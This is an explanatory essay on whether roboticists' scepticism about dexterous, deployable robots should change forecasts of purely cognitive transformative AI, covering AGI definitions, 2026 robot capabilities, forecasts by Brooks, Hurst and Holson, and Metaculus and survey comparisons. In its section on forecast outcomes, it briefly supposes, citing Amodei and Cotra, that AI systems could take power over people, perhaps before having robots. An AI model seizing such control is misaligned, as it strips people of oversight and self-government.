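# Whether robotics expertise bears on forecasts of purely cognitive transformative AI

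## Robots, remote work and the meanings of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The progress that forecasters can draw on is uneven. As of late 2026, AI systems that act through a computer complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. General-purpose robots, which could do most of the physical jobs a person can, still appear mostly in demonstrations. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Steve Newman (2026) writes that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT, no product that ordinary people or even most people in AI can try.

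Many roboticists expect machines to stay clumsy for a long time. Forecasters disagree about whether that expectation should temper predictions about AI that does only cognitive work. Part of the disagreement is factual, and part arises because writers use "transformative AI" and "AGI" for systems that differ widely in how much physical work they could do.

### Definitions with and without a body

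In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He defined it solely by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" that would cover systems that transform the world while lacking many human abilities, possibly including the use of hands. AI without a robot body therefore counts as transformative if its effects are large enough, and how large those effects can get is one of the main points in dispute.

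Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what the machine can do, namely the work people can do, but writers disagree about which work that includes. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues surveyed the definitions in use and found no consensus in industry or academia. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can, which Goldfeder and colleagues point out seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition does not exempt jobs such as carpentry or nursing, so the amount of physical work an AI would have to master depends on how one counts "most". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a body: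 walking into an unfamiliar kitchen and making a cup of coffee.

The purely cognitive version can be defined quite precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100% is AGI; GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 57%. The researchers deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. The closest measure to dexterity is how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer.

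The forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, runs a question on the arrival of the first general AI system that includes a physical task. To count, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it and have the robotic ability to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions. Two forecasters who agree about everything that happens inside computers could give AGI dates many years apart if one includes this robotics requirement and the other uses the ten domains.

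People use the term even more loosely in conversation. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, about a panel she sat on. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists expected it by 2030. Eight of them then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, they fell back on a much weaker definition, under which AGI more or less exists already.

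In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that fits the present subject better. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every interface that a person working virtually has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and it can work on a task for hours, days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

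*Purely cognitive AI* is AI of this general type, at any level of skill, that acts only through a computer, by writing, programming, doing research, sending messages and controlling connected devices, and has no general-purpose robot body. It is usually measured against *remote work*, the work a person can do entirely through a computer. Cotra, using a concept from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, expects AI to do every remote task better than the best human expert in that field, probably in the early 2030s.

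A "purely cognitive" AI can still affect the physical world through others. The AI Amodei describes can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, but other people or machines have to carry out those instructions. Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world may limit the system, and forecasters disagree widely about how much.

### General-purpose robots in late 2026

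Videos are a poor guide to what robots can do, since viewers cannot tell how many failed attempts came before the one shown. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI in February, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks on a scale from early research to production deployment. They excluded the scripted and remotely operated machines that make up most of the world's industrial robots. All three navigation tasks (moving a person through a large building, delivering food, and inspecting things under water) had reached at least pilot deployment. Of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, only picking and placing warehouse goods had got that far, and in a warehouse a company can design the surroundings around the robot.

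In the laboratory, robots could fold laundry, tidy a bedroom and sort parcels on a conveyor belt. Cooking a simple meal and assembling IKEA furniture were still in early research. In the best furniture demonstration Rivière and Denain could find, the robot positioned the planks and a human drove in the screws.

They explain the split between moving and handling by tolerance for error. Being ten centimetres off course does no harm when a robot is crossing a room, but it does when the robot is reaching for a glass. They identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with objects, rooms and tasks that were not in the robot's training. Most demonstrations show a robot doing one task in one place after training on exactly that.

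Robots have improved since February. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that a single AI model could control a humanoid's entire body, though its dexterity still lagged. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported that two start-ups, Generalist and Skild AI, had announced models that learn a new task from one demonstration, and that a humanoid in Beijing had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record.

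The sprint reveals little about how well robots can work, however, because a floor stays put when a robot runs on it, whereas most useful jobs involve objects that move, bend or spill when touched. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, admitted to the newsletter that people, himself included, are bad at judging what is impressive in a robot. Acrobatics that few humans could manage may be within a robot's reach, he said, while picking up a Coke can turns out to be very hard. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for humans are easy for machines, and some that are easy for humans are hard for machines.

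Robots at work look more modest than robots on stage. The American company Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in safety enclosures, away from human staff. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, Understanding AI's reporter watched a robot take around 40 seconds to lift each box off a shelf and drop it into a chute; the manufacturer said that newer installations were twice as fast. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article of 8 October, put worldwide shipments of humanoids in 2025 at roughly 15,000, nearly 90% of them Chinese-made. It added that Neo, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, still needs a remote operator for most tasks. (That operator is, strictly speaking, doing remote work, so the line between remote and physical jobs is less clean than it first looks.)

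Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) in November that he sees a "huge inflection" in what humanoids can do. The case for humanoids is that they could work in places and use tools designed for people, but this assumes functioning humanoids, which he said "absolutely" do not exist today.

### What roboticists predict

Rodney Brooks is probably the best-known sceptic. He began graduate work in AI in 1976 and later co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and the warehouse-robot company Robust AI. Brooks (2026) forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". An excellent hand in a laboratory would not prove him wrong, because the forecast covers only deployable dexterity. He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to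 be near people unless engineers invent new types of mechanical system.

He has also scored a longer list of his dated predictions each year since 1 January 2018. In most of them, he predicts only that something will happen *no earlier than* a given year. Brooks (2026) reviewed the list again in the middle of the year in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Capability | Date Brooks set in 2018 | His view in mid-2026 |
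|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes | Still open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable product not before 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet, which puts the two product dates "in real danger" |
| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one such task; the real date is much later |
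| Carrying a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration not before 2025, deployment not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration; will take "a lot longer" |

Brooks marked the elder-care and delivery predictions as correct about eighteen months early, because more than eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He dismisses most of the videos as "humanoid theater", filmed in homes that are really movie sets, with wide clear walkways and nobody else around. His record is good, but the form of his predictions makes it look better than it is. A "no earlier than" date is a lower bound, so a delay of any length confirms it, whether two years or forty. The list is therefore decent evidence that he was right to disbelieve the promises of 2018, but weak evidence about when a capable home robot will arrive.

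Jonathan Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, makes humanoid robots, so he has less reason than most to understate their prospects. According to Newsroom America's summary, he estimated that robots will not do useful work in homes for ten years, or until about 2036. He also said the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), he cautioned that the human shape misleads viewers. A dancing robot arm just looks cool, but when people see a humanoid do the same dance, they start to make assumptions about what else it can do.

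Yann LeCun, who works outside robotics and shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He gave no date. His complaint is about intelligence, while Brooks worries at least as much about hands and legs. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains the gap in intelligence by citing LeCun's calculation that by the age of four a child has seen about 50 times more data than the largest language models get in training.

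Benjie Holson, who worked at Brooks's company Robust AI and has since moved to OpenAI, has become more hopeful about home robots. In September 2025 he published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 household tasks that he thought would force the field to advance, including opening doors, peeling an orange, using a key and buttoning a shirt. He expected the hardest to remain unsolved for a year to a year and a half. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed ten or eleven of the 15, depending on the count. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six.

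He changed his mind mainly because the winning robots had no sense of force, which he had assumed they would need to turn a key or spread peanut butter. They had cameras, some of them on the wrist close to the fingers, and could judge pressure from the way things squashed and bent. A person steered the robot through each task hundreds of times, and the company then trained a model on the recordings. The model had already learned from text and images what a teapot is and that one might want to fill it with water.

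Holson himself cautions that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the same robot fail, and he thinks each step towards generality takes about ten times more data. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that the robots succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Turning a sock inside out took 176 recorded examples. In January 2026 Holson set harder challenges, such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, the newsletter could find nobody who had announced a solution to any of them.

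These forecasts are closer together than their tone suggests. Holson's "at least six" years, counted from mid-2026, gives 2032 at the earliest. Hurst's estimate gives 2036, and Brooks expects robot hands to be poor even after that. The outliers are company heads. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid could go on public sale by the end of 2027, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia claimed in January that humanoids would match human ability within the year. Anyone who says that physical work will stay hard to automate for several decades is claiming more than Hurst or Brooks has about robot hands and housework.

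### What a forecast can be about

A prediction of transformative AI may concern at least three outcomes. One is the automation of physical labour, such as building, cleaning, nursing and farming. Another is a sharp acceleration of research and economic growth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said that serious estimates of AI's peak effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to an economy growing by 1,000% a year or more. The third is that AI gains power over people, either because AI systems take control themselves or because a small group uses them to do so. Amodei lists both possibilities among his main worries.

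These outcomes need not arrive together or in any fixed order. AI could do most of the world's software research while people still do the plumbing. Cotra expects AI that beats every expert at remote work to use human labour to build robots for itself. She leaves open whether it would already have taken over by then, so on her account AI could take power before it has robots.

Robotics can bear on a forecast in two ways. It has *causal relevance* when the predicted outcome requires capable robots. For example, someone might predict that machines will do most hands-on elderly care by 2035. This care includes getting people out of bed and washing them, and Brooks knows of no robot that does either dependably. If he is right about how long robots will lack these skills, the prediction will fail however capable the software becomes.

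Robotics expertise has *evidential relevance* when slow progress in robotics is a sign of how hard AI in general is. Suppose the prediction is that by 2030 AI will keep a company's accounts with nobody checking, a task that involves no robot. Holson points out that Waymo's driverless cars were on the roads in 2009 but that he could not buy a ride in one until 2024. A forecaster might take those fifteen years as a warning that AI accountants will also be slow to get from an impressive demonstration to work that nobody has to check. The strength of the warning depends on what caused the delay. Bookkeeping has an endless supply of rare and odd situations too, so the lesson carries over if those were the cause, but it hardly does if the cause was the cost of running a fleet or the difficulty of getting cities to accept the cars.

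Some of Brooks's predictions, such as his dates for robot hands and home navigation, are about what machines can physically do. He also predicts that before 2048 no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and that before 2050 none will understand its own existence as a six-year-old understands people. These are largely claims about minds, and it is unclear whether fifty years of building robots is the right preparation for making them.

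## The view that robotics scepticism limits only forecasts of physical labour

The simplest answer is that it is not. On this view, roboticists are worth listening to about when machines will nurse, build and clean, but their doubts give nobody a reason to change a forecast about software or research. The case has three premises:

1. Expertise in robotics is knowledge of how machines grasp things, move around and work reliably in the physical world.
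2. Some transformative outcomes do not require machines to do any of this.
3. An expert's doubts should lower the probability of an outcome only if that outcome depends on the things the expert knows about.

If all three premises are true, a forecaster can accept all of Brooks's predictions about robot hands without changing the probability they assign to the outcomes in premise 2.

The conclusion gives no reason to expect that purely cognitive AI will be transformative or that it will come soon. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that AI will disappoint, perhaps because the models stay unreliable or the money runs out, but they could not cite the clumsiness of robots as a reason.

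Both premises are disputed. Those who reject the first, including Brooks, think that building robots teaches people about intelligence in general. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* recounts how, early in his career, he attacked the then-dominant idea in AI that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, and built robots in which simple sensors triggered simple behaviours. If minds develop through bodies interacting with their surroundings, an expert on robot bodies also knows something about minds. In a Bloomberg column, *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, Thorbecke (2026) makes the milder claim that connecting words to physical sensations still matters, though she grants that language models have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected".

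Economists who expect physical bottlenecks to hold back research and growth reject premise 2, at least for those outcomes. Anyone who treats robotics as a case history would reject premise 3. Their argument needs only the observation that robots took far longer than their makers promised and a suspicion that other kinds of AI will too, so it doesn't require a theory of how physical skill relates to thinking.

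A fourth group does not dispute the premises but expects AI that can do all remote work to solve robotics soon afterwards. On this view, the roboticists' doubts would limit even forecasts of physical labour only briefly.

### What roboticists know

Premise 1 seems less obvious in light of the difficulties in robotics that Newman listed in September 2026. Many of them are physical, as the premise requires, and don't matter for predicting when AI will write good legal briefs. A human hand, for example, has roughly two dozen ways of bending and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it on one attribute or another, but none matches its combination of flexibility, strength, sensitivity and durability. Companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but those sensors don't survive heavy use.

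Other items on the list are about thinking. A robot tidying a living room must plan the order in which to pick things up, and a robot removing a bolt must change its plan if the bolt is stuck. A robot helping a nursing-home resident must know how much help that person needs, and whether a hitch in their stride is normal or a sign that they are about to fall. Office work has the same kinds of difficulty. Newman remarks that when current AI fails at knowledge work, it is often because nobody gave it enough context.

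So premise 1 is false if it means that roboticists know only about physical things. A weaker version survives, which is that physical work is what they know better than other people do. A forecaster who wants to know how well software handles planning and common sense can examine the software itself. Newman thinks that language models are making great strides in these areas, and one reason he gives for robots having a harder time is that the models could learn from a large share of all the books ever written, plus the web. Roboticists' difficulties with planning are therefore indirect evidence about something that forecasters can observe directly.

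In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks urges himself to make predictions only "in fields where I know something". Under the heading "What I Nearly Got Wrong", he recalls that Bitcoin was trading at about $13,000 the day before he published his predictions in 2018. He thought the price was insane and almost added a date by which it would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in pricing cryptocurrencies.

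Brooks's rule would amount to premise 1 if he counted only robot bodies as his field, but he defines his field much more broadly. His five predictions for the decade to 2036 concern quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of artificial neuron, and large language models. His 2018 list has a single table for "Robotics, AI, and ML" and another for human spaceflight. Language models fit the rule, since he has spent fifty years in AI. Quantum computing and human spaceflight are harder to reconcile with it, unless a little knowledge counts as knowing "something".

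Brooks's justification is that he mostly predicts speeds: how fast research ideas mature, hype spreads, companies deploy a technology at scale, and the technology changes the economy. He bases his estimates on decades of watching AI and robotics. He is therefore claiming expertise in the pace of technology, which would apply to an AI accountant as much as to a robot hand. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August, Brooks (2026) applied one argument to both language models replacing white-collar workers and humanoids replacing blue-collar ones. He wrote that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale to do so. Whatever one makes of his record on software, he clearly thinks his doubts extend beyond physical work.

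Brooks is much more tentative about machine learning than about home robots, on which he writes "with conviction" because a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In November, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) credited neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with "tremendous success after success". He compared them to steam power, which kept transforming the world for about two hundred years and then, around 1900, stopped being the best answer to new problems. He wrote that current methods may also reach their limits, but "We do not know" when, or how far they can go.

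Brooks's doubts about robots are hard to use against forecasts of AI mathematicians or programmers. He is firm about what robot hands will not do by 2036 and about how slowly economies change, but he does not claim to know the limits of machine learning. His most confident statement about the future of language models concerns how fast businesses will adopt them, which a forecaster can assess without knowing anything about robot hands.

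### What AI has done without a body

Premise 2 is partly a factual claim, and a lot of evidence for it appeared in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, found the proof under his guidance. Alpöge steered the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

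Other results appeared in October and November:

- On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method.
- On 26 October OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) explains it in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic had a refutation too, and wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input.
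- On 24 November OpenAI released an algorithm that settles one of the main open problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints, according to Sophie Huiberts (2026) in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. None of this work needed a robot, although people first had to build the data centres. The systems searched for ideas, wrote them down and in several cases had them checked, all on computers.

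These results refute the strong claim that a machine needs a body before it can do difficult and original intellectual work. They support premise 2 less directly, because proving a theorem does not in itself transform the world. Mathematics and programming also suit AI unusually well, since a computer can often check the answer. In a 2025 article on why so little work had been automated, Epoch AI warned against generalising from one domain. It pointed out that anyone who judged AI by its chess in the early 1990s would have concluded that machines could handle tasks that take people hours or days, even though most ordinary tasks were still far beyond them.

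The comparison with chess is limited because a chess program of the 1990s could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers letters. AI research uses software, so progress in writing it may speed up further progress, as progress in chess could not. Still, by some measures remote work makes up only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy, according to Epoch AI. If AI did all of it and nothing else changed, people would still do about two-thirds of the tasks. The transformative outcomes that premise 2 needs must therefore come from something beyond replacing office workers one by one. The main candidates are much faster research and AI that gains power over people.

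### How forecasting questions treat robots

Some forecasters leave robots out from the start. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, models when AI will reach a series of milestones. One, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), is the "Automated Coder", meaning the full automation of coding. A later update adds the test that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Another milestone is superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A roboticist's scepticism about robot hands could prove correct for fifty years without directly affecting either milestone. The group's forecast dates moved several years later in December 2025 and slightly earlier in a 2026 update. Its update of 10 November 2026 was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

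Metaculus has questions of both kinds, so we can compare them. The harder one is the question with the model Ferrari. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college admissions test) and learn an old Atari game.

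| Date of estimate | "Weakly general" AI (no robot task) | General AI (includes a robot task) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Around mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | no newer figure | 15 April 2030 |

These are medians, the dates by which the crowd thinks each system is as likely as not to have appeared. The latest Metaculus median for general AI is April 2030. The gap between the two medians shrank from more than five and a half years in October 2025 to just over three by mid-2026, almost entirely because of changes in the forecast for the question that includes a robot. At first glance, the gap seems to measure how much the crowd thinks robots will delay AI, and its narrowing seems to show how fast that delay is shrinking.

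Comparing the two questions is a poor way to measure the effect of the robot requirement, because they differ in much more than that. Besides the long Turing test and the model car, the harder question, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, requires a system to average at least 90% on a broad test of expert knowledge and to pass a programming test. The easier question requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT papers. Few modern models could meet that condition, and no company has much reason to, so the question's median may be late for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

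The robot task is also easier than it appears, because one demonstration is enough and the robot can have whatever hardware suits the job. A laboratory machine that built one model car, very slowly, could meet the condition even if every robot on sale still had trouble handling soft objects such as socks. Brooks's forecast is about the dexterity of deployable robots, so he and the Metaculus crowd could both be right.

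The crowd's answers are also not consistent enough to subtract one from another with much confidence. In the mid-2026 figures from Metaculus, a separate and much smaller group expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the larger group's date for general AI. Medians cannot strictly be added like this, and different people answered the two questions. The same objections apply to treating the gap in the table as the crowd's estimate of how long robots will take.

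People who answered the same question, with a robot included in the definition of general AI, have disagreed by more than that gap. The superforecasters (people with excellent records on political questions) in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. A year later Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. The robot requirement does not explain the eighteen-year difference, because both forecasts included it.

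80,000 Hours makes a more basic complaint, that the harder question is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because robotics lags behind, so AI might do remote jobs or help with scientific research well before any robot builds the car. But it also doesn't test whether a system can pursue a long project or have a new scientific idea, so one could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Forecasters who care about whether AI will speed up research would do better to ask about that directly.

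Another comparison, drawn from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, is even more misleading. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. In the 2022 survey, those dates were 2060 and 2164.

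The first milestone already requires capable robots, because "every task" includes changing a tyre and lifting a patient. This rules out reading the 69 years between the two milestones as the engineering time needed to get from artificial minds to capable robots. Occupations are just bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job. If the respondents had taken the definitions literally, they would not have dated the second milestone later than the first.

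So something other than robots must explain at least part of the gap. 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, in a world where machines do everything better. That fits badly with the survey's design, because AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage and to consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt. Its other suggestion, that respondents did not think very carefully, is more plausible because AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to notice that the answers conflicted.

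The word "occupation" may also bring to mind difficulties that "task" does not. Epoch AI's article gives the example of email. By 2025 language models could write a decent message faster than anyone could type it, yet people still answered their own email. The models lacked information such as whether the recipient wanted the job on offer, what the two correspondents had discussed over lunch, or when either of them was free. A researcher may be more likely to consider these obstacles when asked about a job than when asked about a task. Some respondents may well have thought of robots too, but the survey does not show how many.

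The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers in these surveys had been slow to foresee progress in software. In 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. A more recent panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by April and May 2026 the panel's members had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. The institute has asked about robotics and AI research in separate rounds, which is a better way to learn what people think about each than comparing two broad definitions.

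### How much a roboticist's argument should move a forecast

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a 40% chance to transformative AI by 2035 and sorts the ways it could happen into two groups that do not overlap. Routes that don't require capable robots, such as a great acceleration of research done on computers, account for 30 of the 40 percentage points. Routes that do require them, such as robots taking over most of construction and manufacturing, account for the other 10. A future in which AI first transforms research and later builds good robots belongs in the first group, because the transformation did not depend on the robots.

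A roboticist now persuades her that capable robots are much less likely by 2035 than she had thought, and she cuts the second group by three quarters. The 10 points become 2.5, the 30 stay as they were, and her total falls from 40% to 32.5%. If all 40 points had needed robots, the same argument would have brought her down to 10%. The new total is always the points that need no robots plus a quarter of those that do:

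| Points that need no robots | Points that need robots | Total after the roboticist's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40% |
| 30 | 10 | 32.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 10 | 30 | 17.5% |
| 0 | 40 | 10% |

The roboticist's argument is equally strong in every row. The rows differ in how the forecaster divided her 40 points, which she did on the basis of premise 2 before the conversation began. Two people can therefore agree with everything Brooks writes about hands and still draw very different conclusions about AI. An economist who thinks research will stall for lack of laboratory technicians would move points from the first column to the second. That economist and our forecaster disagree about laboratories and growth, and roboticists have no special authority on either.

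The example covers only causal relevance. It assumes premise 3, that bad news about robots is no evidence about the 30 points that do not need them. Premise 3 is false as a general rule. A doctor who discovers that a company hid the side effects of one drug has learned something about the company's other drugs, including those for diseases the doctor has never treated. Slow progress in robotics could bear on the 30 points in the same way.

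Even a modest effect of this kind would matter. If the history of robotics led the forecaster to cut the first group by a quarter, she would lose 7.5 points, as many as she lost by cutting the second group by three quarters, and her total would fall to 25%. Whether she should make that cut depends, as with the driverless cars, on what caused the delays. She would also have to weigh those delays against what software has done in the meantime.

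## The view that roboticists' lessons apply to all AI

Speech recognition doesn't require a physical body, but like robotics, it took much longer than predicted. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many others in the field believed natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates, perhaps the most persistent, predicted at various times from 1997 onward that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

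If forecasts about speech were too early for the same reasons as forecasts about robots, motors and joints cannot fully explain the errors. The forecaster who assigned 30 of her 40 percentage points to routes that need no robots would then have a reason to cut the 30 as well. Speech isn't a perfect test, because hearing is a form of perception, and perception is a hard problem in robotics. But the argument does not rest on speech alone, and Brooks has set it out in some detail.

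### Three lessons from building robots

Brooks (2017) described seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. One is to infer general competence from a single good performance. If a stranger tells us that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that she also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far one flies and whether a three-month-old baby could join in. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could only produce the caption, but people who saw it credited the software with everything a human would need to know to write it. Hurst makes the same complaint about dancing humanoids.

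Roboticists also learn that a system can work in a demonstration and still be far from dependable. On 20 December 2025 a power cut across San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to the company, they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks, who recounts this in his January scorecard, thinks the requests were in effect a debugging feature still in use without enough people to answer them. An AI accountant that refers odd invoices to a person would have the same problem if a tax rule changed and it suddenly referred more invoices than the staff could check.

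The remaining lesson is that adoption is slow. In 2017 Brooks argued this mostly from hardware. He regularly saw factory PCs running Windows 3.0, which came out in 1990, and even new factories relied on a type of controller introduced in 1968 that imitates electrical relays. He treated software as the exception. A web company can release new features almost hourly because an extra copy costs almost nothing. He thought AI researchers were wrongly assuming that the rest of the world worked like that.

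By August 2026, Brooks had dropped most of that exception. He now says that each stage in the life of a technology, including software, moves at its own speed.

| Stage | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| From a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Researchers published the first model neurons in 1943; neural networks took over image labelling in 2012 |
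| From a well-engineered software product to mass adoption | Typically 20 years or more | Linux appeared in 1991; Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| The same for hardware | Longer still | A car drove itself on a German motorway in 1987; driverless taxis are still a tiny share of San Francisco's cars |
| From deployment at scale to a reshaped economy | More than 50 years | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

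Hype moves much faster than adoption, and so does the "gold rush" that follows a laboratory success, when variations on the same idea appear every six months or so. Brooks thinks people see the pace of the gold rush and expect adoption of both language models and humanoid robots to match it.

Brooks's lesson about competence is hard to extend from robots to software. If a machine's success at one task is a poor guide to how it will do at another, so is its failure. A doctor would worry about a person who couldn't pick up a glass or tie a shoelace, but a robot's failure at these tasks is weak evidence about whether a language model can run a research project.

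He also appealed to experience more directly in EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a podcast interview, where he said that the people who worried about AI had never worked in the field and were missing "how hard it is". Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied in the comments with a list of AI researchers who did worry, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, and Dario Amodei. Wiblin was right. People with plenty of hands-on experience of AI disagree about whether to worry, though that experience may well teach caution.

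### The claim that intelligence needs a body

If intelligence depends on having a body, that would be a stronger reason to listen to roboticists. Brooks's best-known slogan is "The world is its own best model", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived in October in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*. A robot that can look at a room doesn't need a stored description of it, and on this view a mind that has only descriptions lacks something basic.

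The theorems AI has recently proved and the programs it has written already rule out the strong claim that understanding requires a body. Defenders of that claim can still argue that models borrowed their understanding from the embodied people who wrote their training text. That could well be true, but it does not help predict failure, since the models have already learned from that text. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) similarly argues that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition, and that it could in theory acquire such intuition without a body, although having a body makes the problem much more tractable.

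Since 1991, Brooks has distinguished between being situated and being embodied, two properties that are often both called "embodied". A machine is *situated* if it responds to the world as it is now rather than to an abstract description of it. It is *embodied* if it has a body whose actions directly affect what it senses. Brooks gives the example of a talking robot face that reacts well to the person in front of it, which is situated but hardly embodied. A programming agent that edits live files, runs them and reads the error messages is arguably situated too, in a computer system.

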